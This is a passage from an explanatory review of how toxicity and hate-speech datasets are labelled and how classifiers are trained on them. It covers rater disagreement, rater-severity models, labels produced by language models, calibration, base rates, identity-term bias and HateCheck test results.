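(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 80%, although the majority said "not toxic". If only 10% of comments are toxic, it drops to 31%, because the good rater's "toxic" label is then more likely to be a false alarm.

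The method works well when raters differ mainly in care or skill. But it assumes every text has one true label, so it treats a consistent difference of opinion as error. Suppose the ten raters from groups A and B judge 100 comments. All ten call 10 of the comments toxic, nobody objects to 80, and the remaining 10 split like Comment 1, with the same four members of group A objecting each time. Starting from the majority's answers, the method estimates that those four people wrongly flag 11% of harmless comments and that group B never misses a toxic one. Since nobody in group B objected to Comment 1, the estimated probability that it is toxic falls to 0, whereas the original share of 0.4 showed that some raters had objected.

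### The Berkeley hate speech scale

Kennedy and colleagues replaced the single question with ten narrower ones. These cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, a group's status as inferior or superior, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). A statistical model combines the answers into one score on a scale from supportive speech, through neutral speech, to calls for genocide.

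The model belongs to a family named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, which is also used for school tests. In a test, a pupil's chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the comment takes the pupil's place: the more hateful it is, the likelier it is to get a high rating on any question. A question about genocide is "difficult" because only an extreme comment gets a high rating on it. The model also allows for strict and lenient raters, much as an exam board might allow for its markers:

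log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares the probabilities of two neighbouring answers, such as "strongly agree" and "agree". On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ reflects how rare the higher of the two answers is. The name "severity" is misleading, because a severe rater needs more evidence before giving a hateful rating.

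For example, a comment might have θ = 1 and a question about insults δ = 0, with τₖ = 0. For a rater with α = 0, the right side is 1, so the odds of the more hateful answer are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a more severe rater with α = 1, the odds are even. On a question about genocide with δ = 3, the odds that the first rater gives the more hateful answer are about 1 to 7. The model estimates all these values together, and the comment's label is its estimated θ.

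The model can distinguish a rater's severity from a comment's mildness only if raters judge some of the same comments. Each of the 11,143 raters therefore judged 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set. The raters were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for small tasks. They earned $7 for a job that took a median of 49 minutes, or about $8.57 an hour.

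Unusually, Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a low kappa does not show that the labels are bad, because two raters who differ in severity should give different answers. In their view, each rater only needs to be consistent. The final scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

The model's main weakness is that it gives each rater only one severity. It can represent a rater who is easily offended by everything, but not one who is easily offended only by comments about their own group. If group A objected to Comment 1 because it was about them, their ratings would fit the model poorly. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the project removed raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform for the model, as well as those who had extreme severities, finished too quickly or failed other checks. That left 8,472 raters and 39,565 of the 50,070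 comments. Removing careless raters improves the data, but a measure of poor fit cannot always distinguish them from raters with an unusual but consistent view.

### Labels written by language models

The cheapest labels come from language models. ToxiGen gave each statement written by GPT-3 the same label as its prompt, toxic or not. Atil and colleagues found these labels particularly noisy. For TRuST, they paid their student raters $10 an hour to label 11,498 texts and used their best models to label the rest of the nearly 300,000. If the models' labels were as accurate as their best toxicity classifier was in testing (79%), about 60,000 of them would differ from those the students would have given.

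*TOXIFRENCH* is a dataset of 53,622 comments from the forums of jeuxvideo.com, a French video game site. Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, analyse each comment, score its toxicity from 0 to 10 and give a verdict. They labelled a comment non-toxic if the verdict was "non-toxic" or the score was 3 or lower. They labelled about 90% of the comments this way, and one native French speaker labelled the remaining 5,400 or so.

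The team deliberately used few annotators, arguing that a majority vote smooths out minority perspectives. Comment 1 illustrates their concern, but using a single annotator preserves a minority view only if that annotator happens to hold it.

They checked the labels on 500 comments, half of them labelled toxic. When the original annotator labelled these again, 97–98% of the labels matched. A second annotator, paid €15 an hour, agreed with the first on about 90% of the comments, for a kappa of 0.81. That kappa depends heavily on half the sample being toxic, and only 4% of comments in the training data are labelled toxic. The second annotator rated as toxic 16% of the 250 comments that the first had labelled non-toxic. If those 250 were typical of the non-toxic comments in the training data, the second annotator would call about 19% of the training data toxic, and kappa would fall to 0.29.

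The automatic labels matched human judgement on 100% of the relevant comments in the sample, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Even a 2% error rate would put about 970 toxic comments among the 48,000 that the rule labelled non-toxic, which is a lot for a dataset with fewer than 2,700 comments labelled toxic.

Delaval and colleagues then tested a range of models on a balanced set of 1,388 comments. GPT-4o-mini, which had helped to write the labels, was the most accurate at 87%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 84%. The team denies that this is circular, arguing that all the models did almost perfectly on the automatically labelled comments, so the differences between them come from the comments that a person labelled.

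The results give this defence some support. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and its precision of 0.81 imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the non-toxic comments, so it was not simply matching its earlier verdicts. But GPT-4o caught 99% of the toxic comments, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini, and flagged 30% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-4o-mini's lead therefore comes entirely from the non-toxic comments, and it had supplied more than nine in ten of the non-toxic labels in the dataset as a whole. Comparing the two models only on comments that a person had labelled would show whether the lead is real.

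A model can agree with labels from a similar model while both differ from human judgement. Suppose that people would call 20 of 100 comments toxic, but the labelling model misses 8 of them because they are veiled. A second model that misses the same 8 and makes no other errors agrees with the labels on all 100 comments, yet its recall against human judgement is only 60%. Such a test can show that a cheap model reproduces the labels of an expensive one. Testing whether either model matches human judgement requires human labels for a random sample of all the comments, including those that the labelling model labelled with high confidence.

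## Finding out where raters disagree, and why

Researchers check a classifier against human labels, but raters often disagree with each other. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments.

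That figure exaggerates how often raters disagree about typical comments. Half of the comments had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range the team oversampled because raters in a pilot had agreed least there. Agreement also required identical answers on a five-point scale, so "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" counted as a disagreement. But raters disagreed about mild comments too. When the median rating was "not at all toxic", all five raters chose it only 28% of the time. They agreed even less about reasons. When all five considered a comment toxic, they ticked the same set of categories, such as insult or threat, in 0.4% of cases.

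### How much the raters' backgrounds explain

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person will rate a random comment as at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the share of comments that people with the trait would flag if the comparison group flagged 20%.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
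|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

Being a target and being a bystander have opposite effects on ratings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims, while bystanders become desensitised. However, people answered the questions about these experiences after rating the comments, so the task may have affected what they remembered or counted as toxic.

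Goyal and colleagues found much smaller differences. They recruited three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Each group gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. The team had selected two thirds of these comments because they mentioned one of the two identities. The LGBTQ group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 1.04 times the control group's, which would raise a 20% share of toxic ratings to about 21%. The African American group did not differ significantly from the control group on toxicity, though it was more likely to see threats and attacks on identity.

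Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Goyal and colleagues used only raters aged 18 to 35, and their screening test probably removed some of the variety that Kumar and colleagues kept. Averages also hide disagreements in opposite directions. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and no control rater did.

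On about 12% of comments, the average ratings of a specialised group and the control group were at least one point apart on the four-point scale. Some of these gaps are chance, because each average comes from only five people. If half of each group would call a comment "toxic" (−1) and half "not toxic" (1), two panels of five would still be at least a point apart 11% of the time. Most comments are less divisive, so chance probably does not explain the whole 12%. Comparing each panel with a second one from the same group would show how much chance does explain.

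The same caution applies to the finding that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. Raters within every group may disagree more about comments that mention an identity, which would produce more large gaps by chance.

Other work confirms that people outside a group can err on either side. *ModelCitizens* (2025) distinguishes "missed harm", which outsiders overlook, from "amplified harm", which they see in content that the group considers benign. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Replacing outsiders with group members would therefore not always lead to more content being labelled toxic. Group members might also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree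 about texts containing slurs, so no single rater can speak for the community.

### Beliefs and the type of text

Raters' beliefs can explain more of their disagreement than their race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five hostile to Black people, five in African American English, and five that contained swear words but no slurs. The raters then filled in questionnaires about seven attitudes, including racial resentment, free speech and tradition.

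Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. That difference accounts for about 1% of the variation between raters in this sample. Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which corresponds to about 26% of the variation. Political leaning fell in between, with a correlation of −0.37.

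The comparison somewhat overstates the role of beliefs. One of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and the questionnaire measured whether people deny racial inequality. A person who agrees with the post will probably score high on the scale, so the rating and the questionnaire partly measure the same opinion. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the team measured each attitude with a single question. The associations were in the same direction but much weaker.

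Disagreement depends as much on the type of text as on the type of rater. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but found swearing more offensive. A dataset that mixes the two could therefore show no overall difference between conservatives and liberals, as Kumar and colleagues' data did. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, raters further to the right were slightly more likely to label content as hate speech. These results don't support describing conservatives as either more or less sensitive to toxicity in general.

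Research across countries also suggests that raters' beliefs help explain their disagreement. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of about 4,500 sentences from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries, and recorded the raters' moral values as well as their region. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of research on disagreement, cites 2024 work by Davani and colleagues in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background did.

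Low agreement among raters does not necessarily mean that demographic groups disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports similar Krippendorff's alphas for Kumar and colleagues' data (0.27) and for DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations (0.24), but demographic traits predicted ratings strongly in the first and weakly in the second. Together, the studies suggest that a rater's group is worth recording, especially for texts about that group, but is a poor guide to how any individual will rate a text. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's ratings from their group.

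### What changes when raters know the dialect

Surveys like these show which raters disagree but not what would change their minds. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested one possible cause of disagreement, unfamiliarity with African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Words that sound rude to outsiders can be neutral in it. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

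The team first looked for the problem in existing labels. In the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". This alone does not prove that raters misjudged the dialect, because Davidson and colleagues had collected the tweets by searching for listed terms, which could bring in more rude tweets in one dialect than in another.

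The experiment avoids this problem by showing the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers, with each group supplying five ratings per tweet. One group saw only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What raters knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
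|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions are statistically significant except the smallest, from 26.9% to 23.2%. About a quarter of the "yes" answers to the first question depended on raters not knowing the tweet's dialect. Knowing it may have helped them understand the tweets, but they may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Asking raters to paraphrase each tweet would help separate the two explanations, since a rater who understood "his ass" as "him" could write "him" in the paraphrase.

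A rater's race may matter less here than the information raters are given. In the later study of 641 people, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in this dialect. But only about 83 of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

### Separating the causes

Two raters can give different answers to the same text for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

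| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A rater changes their answer when shown the same text again | Repeat some texts; remove or retrain careless raters |
| Unclear instructions | Raters consistently apply different readings of a rule | Rewrite the rule and collect new ratings |
| Missing context | Answers change when raters see the thread or learn who is speaking | Supply the context, or allow "cannot tell" |
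| Different thresholds | One rater flags everything the other flags, and more | Use a graded scale or adjust for severity |
| Different values | Each rater flags texts the other accepts, even with clear instructions and full context | Decide whose judgement the label should represent |

Raters make slips more often than most projects allow for. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two raters with identical views who were each this inconsistent would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time. Researchers can't tell how much disagreement comes from slips unless they show raters the same text more than once.

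Combining a rater's answers into one verdict can magnify mistakes. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 Americans judged the last reply in all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy matters. A single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe from that rater. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, that rater will label about 15% of harmless replies unsafe.

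Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, such as those who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters show judgements that a small panel would miss. When a third of all raters consider a reply unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 21% of the time.

If two raters differ only in their threshold for flagging a comment, their disagreements all go in the same direction. Suppose rater A flags 30 of 100 comments and rater B flags 20. If A's 30 include all of B's 20, the two may rank the comments identically and differ only in strictness. If they have only 5 in common, B objects to 15 comments that A accepts, and no change of threshold would reconcile them.

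Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the same 350 conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. This suggests that the experts were mainly stricter. But they came from the staff who write such guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd did not know.

*Annotators with Attitudes* found that conservative raters were stricter than liberal raters about swearing but more lenient about anti-Black posts. A single measure of rater severity, like the one in the Berkeley hate speech scale, could not explain both differences.

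Disagreement in a dataset can be concentrated between two labels. HateXplain's raters chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement was between the first two, compared with the 33% expected if it were spread evenly across the three possible pairs. These raters agreed that something was wrong with the post but disagreed about how to classify it. The paper treats this as a difference in values, but different thresholds or a vague definition of hate speech would produce the same pattern.

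### Asking raters to sort their own disagreements

Raters can also review their answers and explain the differences. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this for part of *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages. Their raters read each comment in its thread and recorded what it implied, including who it was about and what kind of claim it made. Three expert raters labelled the English comments, then reviewed 47 that they had agreed contained a toxic implication and sorted each remaining difference by its cause.

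A difference was an error if someone had made a mistake, and "orthogonal" if all the answers were correct at once. In one orthogonal case, a comment described police brutality at a Belgian protest. One rater recorded that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters, while the others recorded only that the police had behaved badly. The raters called a difference "subjective" if they read the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid. The remaining differences were "disjunct", mostly cases where someone rejected another rater's reading.

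| Result for the 47 comments | Whom it is about | Kind of claim | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 32 | 18 | 2 |
| Error | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Orthogonal | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Subjective | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Disjunct | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The counts come from the paper's percentages, with mixed cases listed under the most serious cause. For the whole implication, the three raters initially gave the same answer on only 2 of the 47 comments. Of the 45 differences, 18 disappeared once the raters had corrected errors and recognised compatible answers. Another 17 were differences of interpretation that all three could accept, and the raters could not resolve the remaining 10. A low kappa would not have distinguished between these three kinds of difference.

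Schouten and colleagues conclude that the data is of high quality. The exercise gives some support for this, but the raters themselves were the judges, and they could see each other's answers and may have been generous to colleagues. The exercise also left out disagreements about whether a comment was toxic at all, where kappa for the English comments was only 0.35. The method is slow, so the team applied it to just 47 of 499 English comments.

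### Inferring the rule a rater follows

Asking raters to explain their labels takes time, and people are not always right about why they gave an answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead infers each rater's rules from their labels. Language models list concepts, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject", and mark which ones appear in each conversation. A program then looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels. Each set has the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C and D are present", and a conversation that matches none of the rules counts as safe.

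Because every rater's rules use the same list of concepts, the team can compare the rules directly. To test this, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe and another to treat content about drugs as safe. The rules inferred from the two copies' labels reflected this difference. When the team fitted rules to the labels of five language models, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels on new texts.

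Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the smaller DICES set, comparing each person's rules with rules inferred from the expert labels. Three patterns stood out:

- Some people flagged conversations in which the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had replied safely. They seem to have judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge only the last reply.
- Some flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy did not say whether changing the subject was enough.
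- Some flagged follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the policy did not clearly cover either.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a failure to follow the task and the other two as gaps in the policy. Clearer instructions should fix the first, but the policy's owners would have to decide how to handle the others. They also found differences between groups, which they attribute to values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

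An inferred rule shows what triggers a label but not why. Someone who flags a friendly reply to a hateful user may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and believe that friendliness encourages hatred. Asking the person to rate the conversation again with clearer instructions would help distinguish the two. The group differences also come from only 350 conversations, in which many combinations of concepts could fit the same labels, so another sample might yield different rules. The method is best used to find disagreements worth investigating.

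### Error to remove or information to keep

Many researchers have treated disagreement between raters as noise around a correct answer. Some raters do click at random, contradict themselves or judge the wrong part of a conversation, and keeping those ratings for the sake of diversity would treat mistakes as minority opinions. A company that enforces a written policy also needs a single decision about each text, and users can reasonably expect that decision not to depend on which employee reads it.

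The opposing view is that many texts have no single correct label, because toxicity depends partly on how people react. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling differences between groups "bias", since the word implies that the differences should be removed. Others add that a majority label reflects a particular viewpoint. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with raters' judgements of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters with stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it is only weak evidence of whose judgement the scores reflect.

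Whether a single label is appropriate depends on the task. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, follows Röttger and colleagues in accepting one when raters apply a common rule and rejecting it when the aim is to record a range of opinions. The cause of the disagreement also matters. Slips are errors in either kind of project. Misunderstanding African American English is also closer to an error than an opinion, because the rater has mistaken what the author said. But there is no factual answer to whether a chatbot may change the subject when a user insists that the Earth is flat, and a label that hides the disagreement makes the question look settled.

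Disagreement is hardest to handle when it comes from raters' sincere values. A person who sees nothing offensive in an anti-Black post may be attentive, consistent and representative of many readers. Anyone measuring public reaction has to count that person's rating, but a company trying to protect Black users may reasonably give more weight to the people the post attacks. Keeping every rating in the dataset allows both uses, though it does not settle which one is appropriate. Aroyo and colleagues admit that separating sincere belief from noise needs more work, even with over 100 ratings per conversation.

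In most published datasets, disagreements between raters have already been resolved or removed. *Web(er) of Hate* reports that 48 of the datasets it surveyed settled disagreements by simple majority, and 9 discarded the texts on which raters disagreed. Discarding those texts removes the best evidence of an unclear rule or a conflict of values. More than half of the datasets include no information about who the raters were, and only three record their political leanings. Without this information, users cannot check whether a different set of raters would have reversed the labels.

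## Training a classifier and finding its systematic errors

Most toxicity classifiers are built on a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Because the model already has a working knowledge of the language, it only has to learn from the labelled comments which texts raters object to.

### From labels to scores

Lees and colleagues pretrained their version of Perspective on web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments. They hid short stretches making up 15% of each text and trained the model to fill them in. The model processed text as individual bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of looking up words in a fixed list. This helped it handle misspelled insults.

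They then removed the part of the model that fills gaps and added a scoring layer. The rest of the model turns a comment into a list of several hundred numbers. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z, which a formula called the sigmoid converts into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 1.39 gives 0.8. During training, a second formula, the loss, measures how far the score p is from the label y:

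L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If eight of ten raters called a comment toxic, y is 0.8. A score of 0.6 then gives a loss of 0.59, and a score of 0.95 gives 0.64. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the score is 0.8. With a majority label, y is 1 and the loss is lowest at a score of 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss across the dataset.

Unitary's *Detoxify* applies the same method to three freely available pretrained models, using data from Jigsaw's Kaggle competitions. Unitary trained "original" on Wikipedia comments, "unbiased" on Civil Comments, and "multilingual" on both, along with translations. Unitary warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from those in its own software library, so researchers who use Detoxify should report where they got the model as well as which one they ran.

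OpenAI built its moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for several kinds of unwanted content, from a GPT model. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing the model's output layer with eight small networks, one for each category, such as hate, violence or self-harm. By June 2024 the endpoint returned a score and a true-or-false result for each of eleven categories, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of German newspaper comments. The endpoint did not account for differences between national laws.

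### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance of harm

Jigsaw asked raters whether comments were rude or likely to make people leave a discussion, not whether the comments would harm anyone. At best, a score based on these labels estimates the probability that raters would call a text toxic. Such a score is calibrated if raters would judge about 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 to be toxic, and likewise for every other value.

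Perspective's scores were not calibrated for any real collection of comments. Hartmann and colleagues report, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, that the scores were normalised on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose they were perfectly calibrated for that dataset. A score of 0.8 would then mean odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. In a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same score become:

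(4 / 1) × (1 / 49) ≈ 0.08 to 1

That is a probability of about 7.5%. Even a score of 0.98 would mean only a 50% chance that the text is toxic. The calculation assumes that the toxic texts in one collection are like those in the other, and that the same holds for the harmless texts. This is rarely quite true, so a researcher who needs real probabilities should have people label a sample of the texts at each score level.

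Averaging several scores makes the result even harder to interpret. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of German tweets, averages Perspective's scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack. Even if each score were the share of raters who gave a particular answer, as the study assumes, the average would not be the share who gave any one answer.

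Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation didn't mention. An insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's reply might therefore have no effect on the score.

### How rare toxic texts reduce precision

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. In a collection of 10,000 comments of which 2% are toxic, it catches 180 of the 200 toxic comments. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 180 of its 670 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. The table shows the same classifier's performance at other base rates.

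| Share of comments that are toxic | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.17% | 15 | 499 | 3% |

The last row is realistic for a language model service, since Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. At that base rate, at least half of the classifier's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.15% of harmless texts.

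Developers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective to justify using it to classify documents. The classifier in the table could easily have an AUC in that range, yet 73% of its flags are wrong when 2% of comments are toxic.

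Researchers who know the error rates can correct the total. In the 2% example, the classifier flags 6.7% of all comments. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between recall and that rate recovers the true share:

(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The result is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. Someone who believed the false-positive rate was 4% would get 3.1% instead of 2%. The error rates must therefore come from texts like those being measured, such as a language model's outputs.

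To find enough unwanted content for training, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts raters label next. They sent raters some texts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained unwanted content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

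### Harmless sentences that name a group

An early Jigsaw classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the Wikipedia comments used for training. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic.

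To measure the error, the team inserted identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. If harmless sentences that differ only in the identity term get different scores, the term is causing the difference.

To reduce these errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments in length because toxic comments tend to be short. The AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain looks small partly because the AUC covers many terms, such as "atheist", that had always caused few errors.

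An AUC calculated separately for each group can miss this type of bias. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions gay people. It still ranks toxic comments about them above harmless ones, so the group's AUC stays high, but many harmless comments now exceed the threshold. A better test compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* says that the competition behind the "unbiased" Detoxify model included this comparison in its scoring, and reports less biased predictions on harmless sentences that mention identities.

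Perspective also improved, at least in English. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* cites AUCs of 0.96 to 1.0 for all the English identity terms tested with templates. Lees and colleagues found that the problem persisted in other languages. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", harmless sentences containing the word scored at least as high as toxic sentences about other groups about half the time or more (an AUC of 0.5 or less).

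An early version of OpenAI's classifier made the same error, labelling the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "⟨subject⟩ is selfish" and filled them with either a group or an object, such as "black blanket". A classifier can get both versions right only by detecting the combination of a group and an insult.

Markov and colleagues measured the effect with the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric summarises precision across all levels of recall and, unlike the AUC, depends on the base rate. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it from 0.417 to 0.551 for hate, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic raised it further, to 0.843. These figures cover hate in general, so they don't show how much of the identity bias disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the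 hate score.

### What HateCheck revealed

Template sentences can test for many other errors. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research to find out what classifiers get wrong. They wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short English texts. Each harmless text closely resembles a hateful one, so a classifier that relies on keywords will fail on one or the other. Trained raters almost always agreed with the intended labels.

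The team tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so these results describe an earlier version. In the examples below, X stands for the name of a group.

| Test | Example | Correct answer | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "I am going to shoot the next X I see." | Hateful | 100% |
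| Implicit insult | "X belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 85% |
| Disguised spelling | "X lives aren't worth sh1t." | Hateful | 68% |
| Harmless swearing | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | Not hateful | 98% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two X." | Not hateful | 84% |
| Praise for a group | "X are great." | Not hateful | 54% |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur used in a friendly or proud way | Not hateful | 28% |
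| Counterspeech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling X disgusting." | Not hateful | 18% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'X are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 16% |
| Negated hate | "No X deserves to die." | Not hateful | 4% |

Perspective correctly labelled 90% of the hateful texts but only 48% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 77%, not much better than the 69% a program would get by labelling everything hateful. With a higher threshold, it would have mislabelled fewer harmless texts but probably missed more hateful ones.

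Errors on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate, matter especially for language models. If a user insults a religious group and a chatbot replies by quoting the insult and explaining why it is wrong, a classifier prone to these errors may label the reply hateful. A chatbot that changed the subject would get a better score. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2024 research in which Perspective still labelled counterspeech as hateful, so the problem persisted after the 2020 version.

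Reclaimed slurs are terms of abuse that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Perspective misclassified all 51 test sentences that contained one of three such slurs, two homophobic and one racist. Collecting more harmless examples may help, but the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another.

A classifier can score well on harmless texts by flagging almost nothing. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, got 96% of the negated sentences right this way but recognised just 9% of the hateful texts. Röttger and colleagues also caution that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Passing is even weaker evidence if the classifier's training data included the test. OpenAI's training data included HateCheck sentences, and 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful. Markov and colleagues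 suspect that this is why their model labelled the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate.

### Hate without swearing, and swearing without hate

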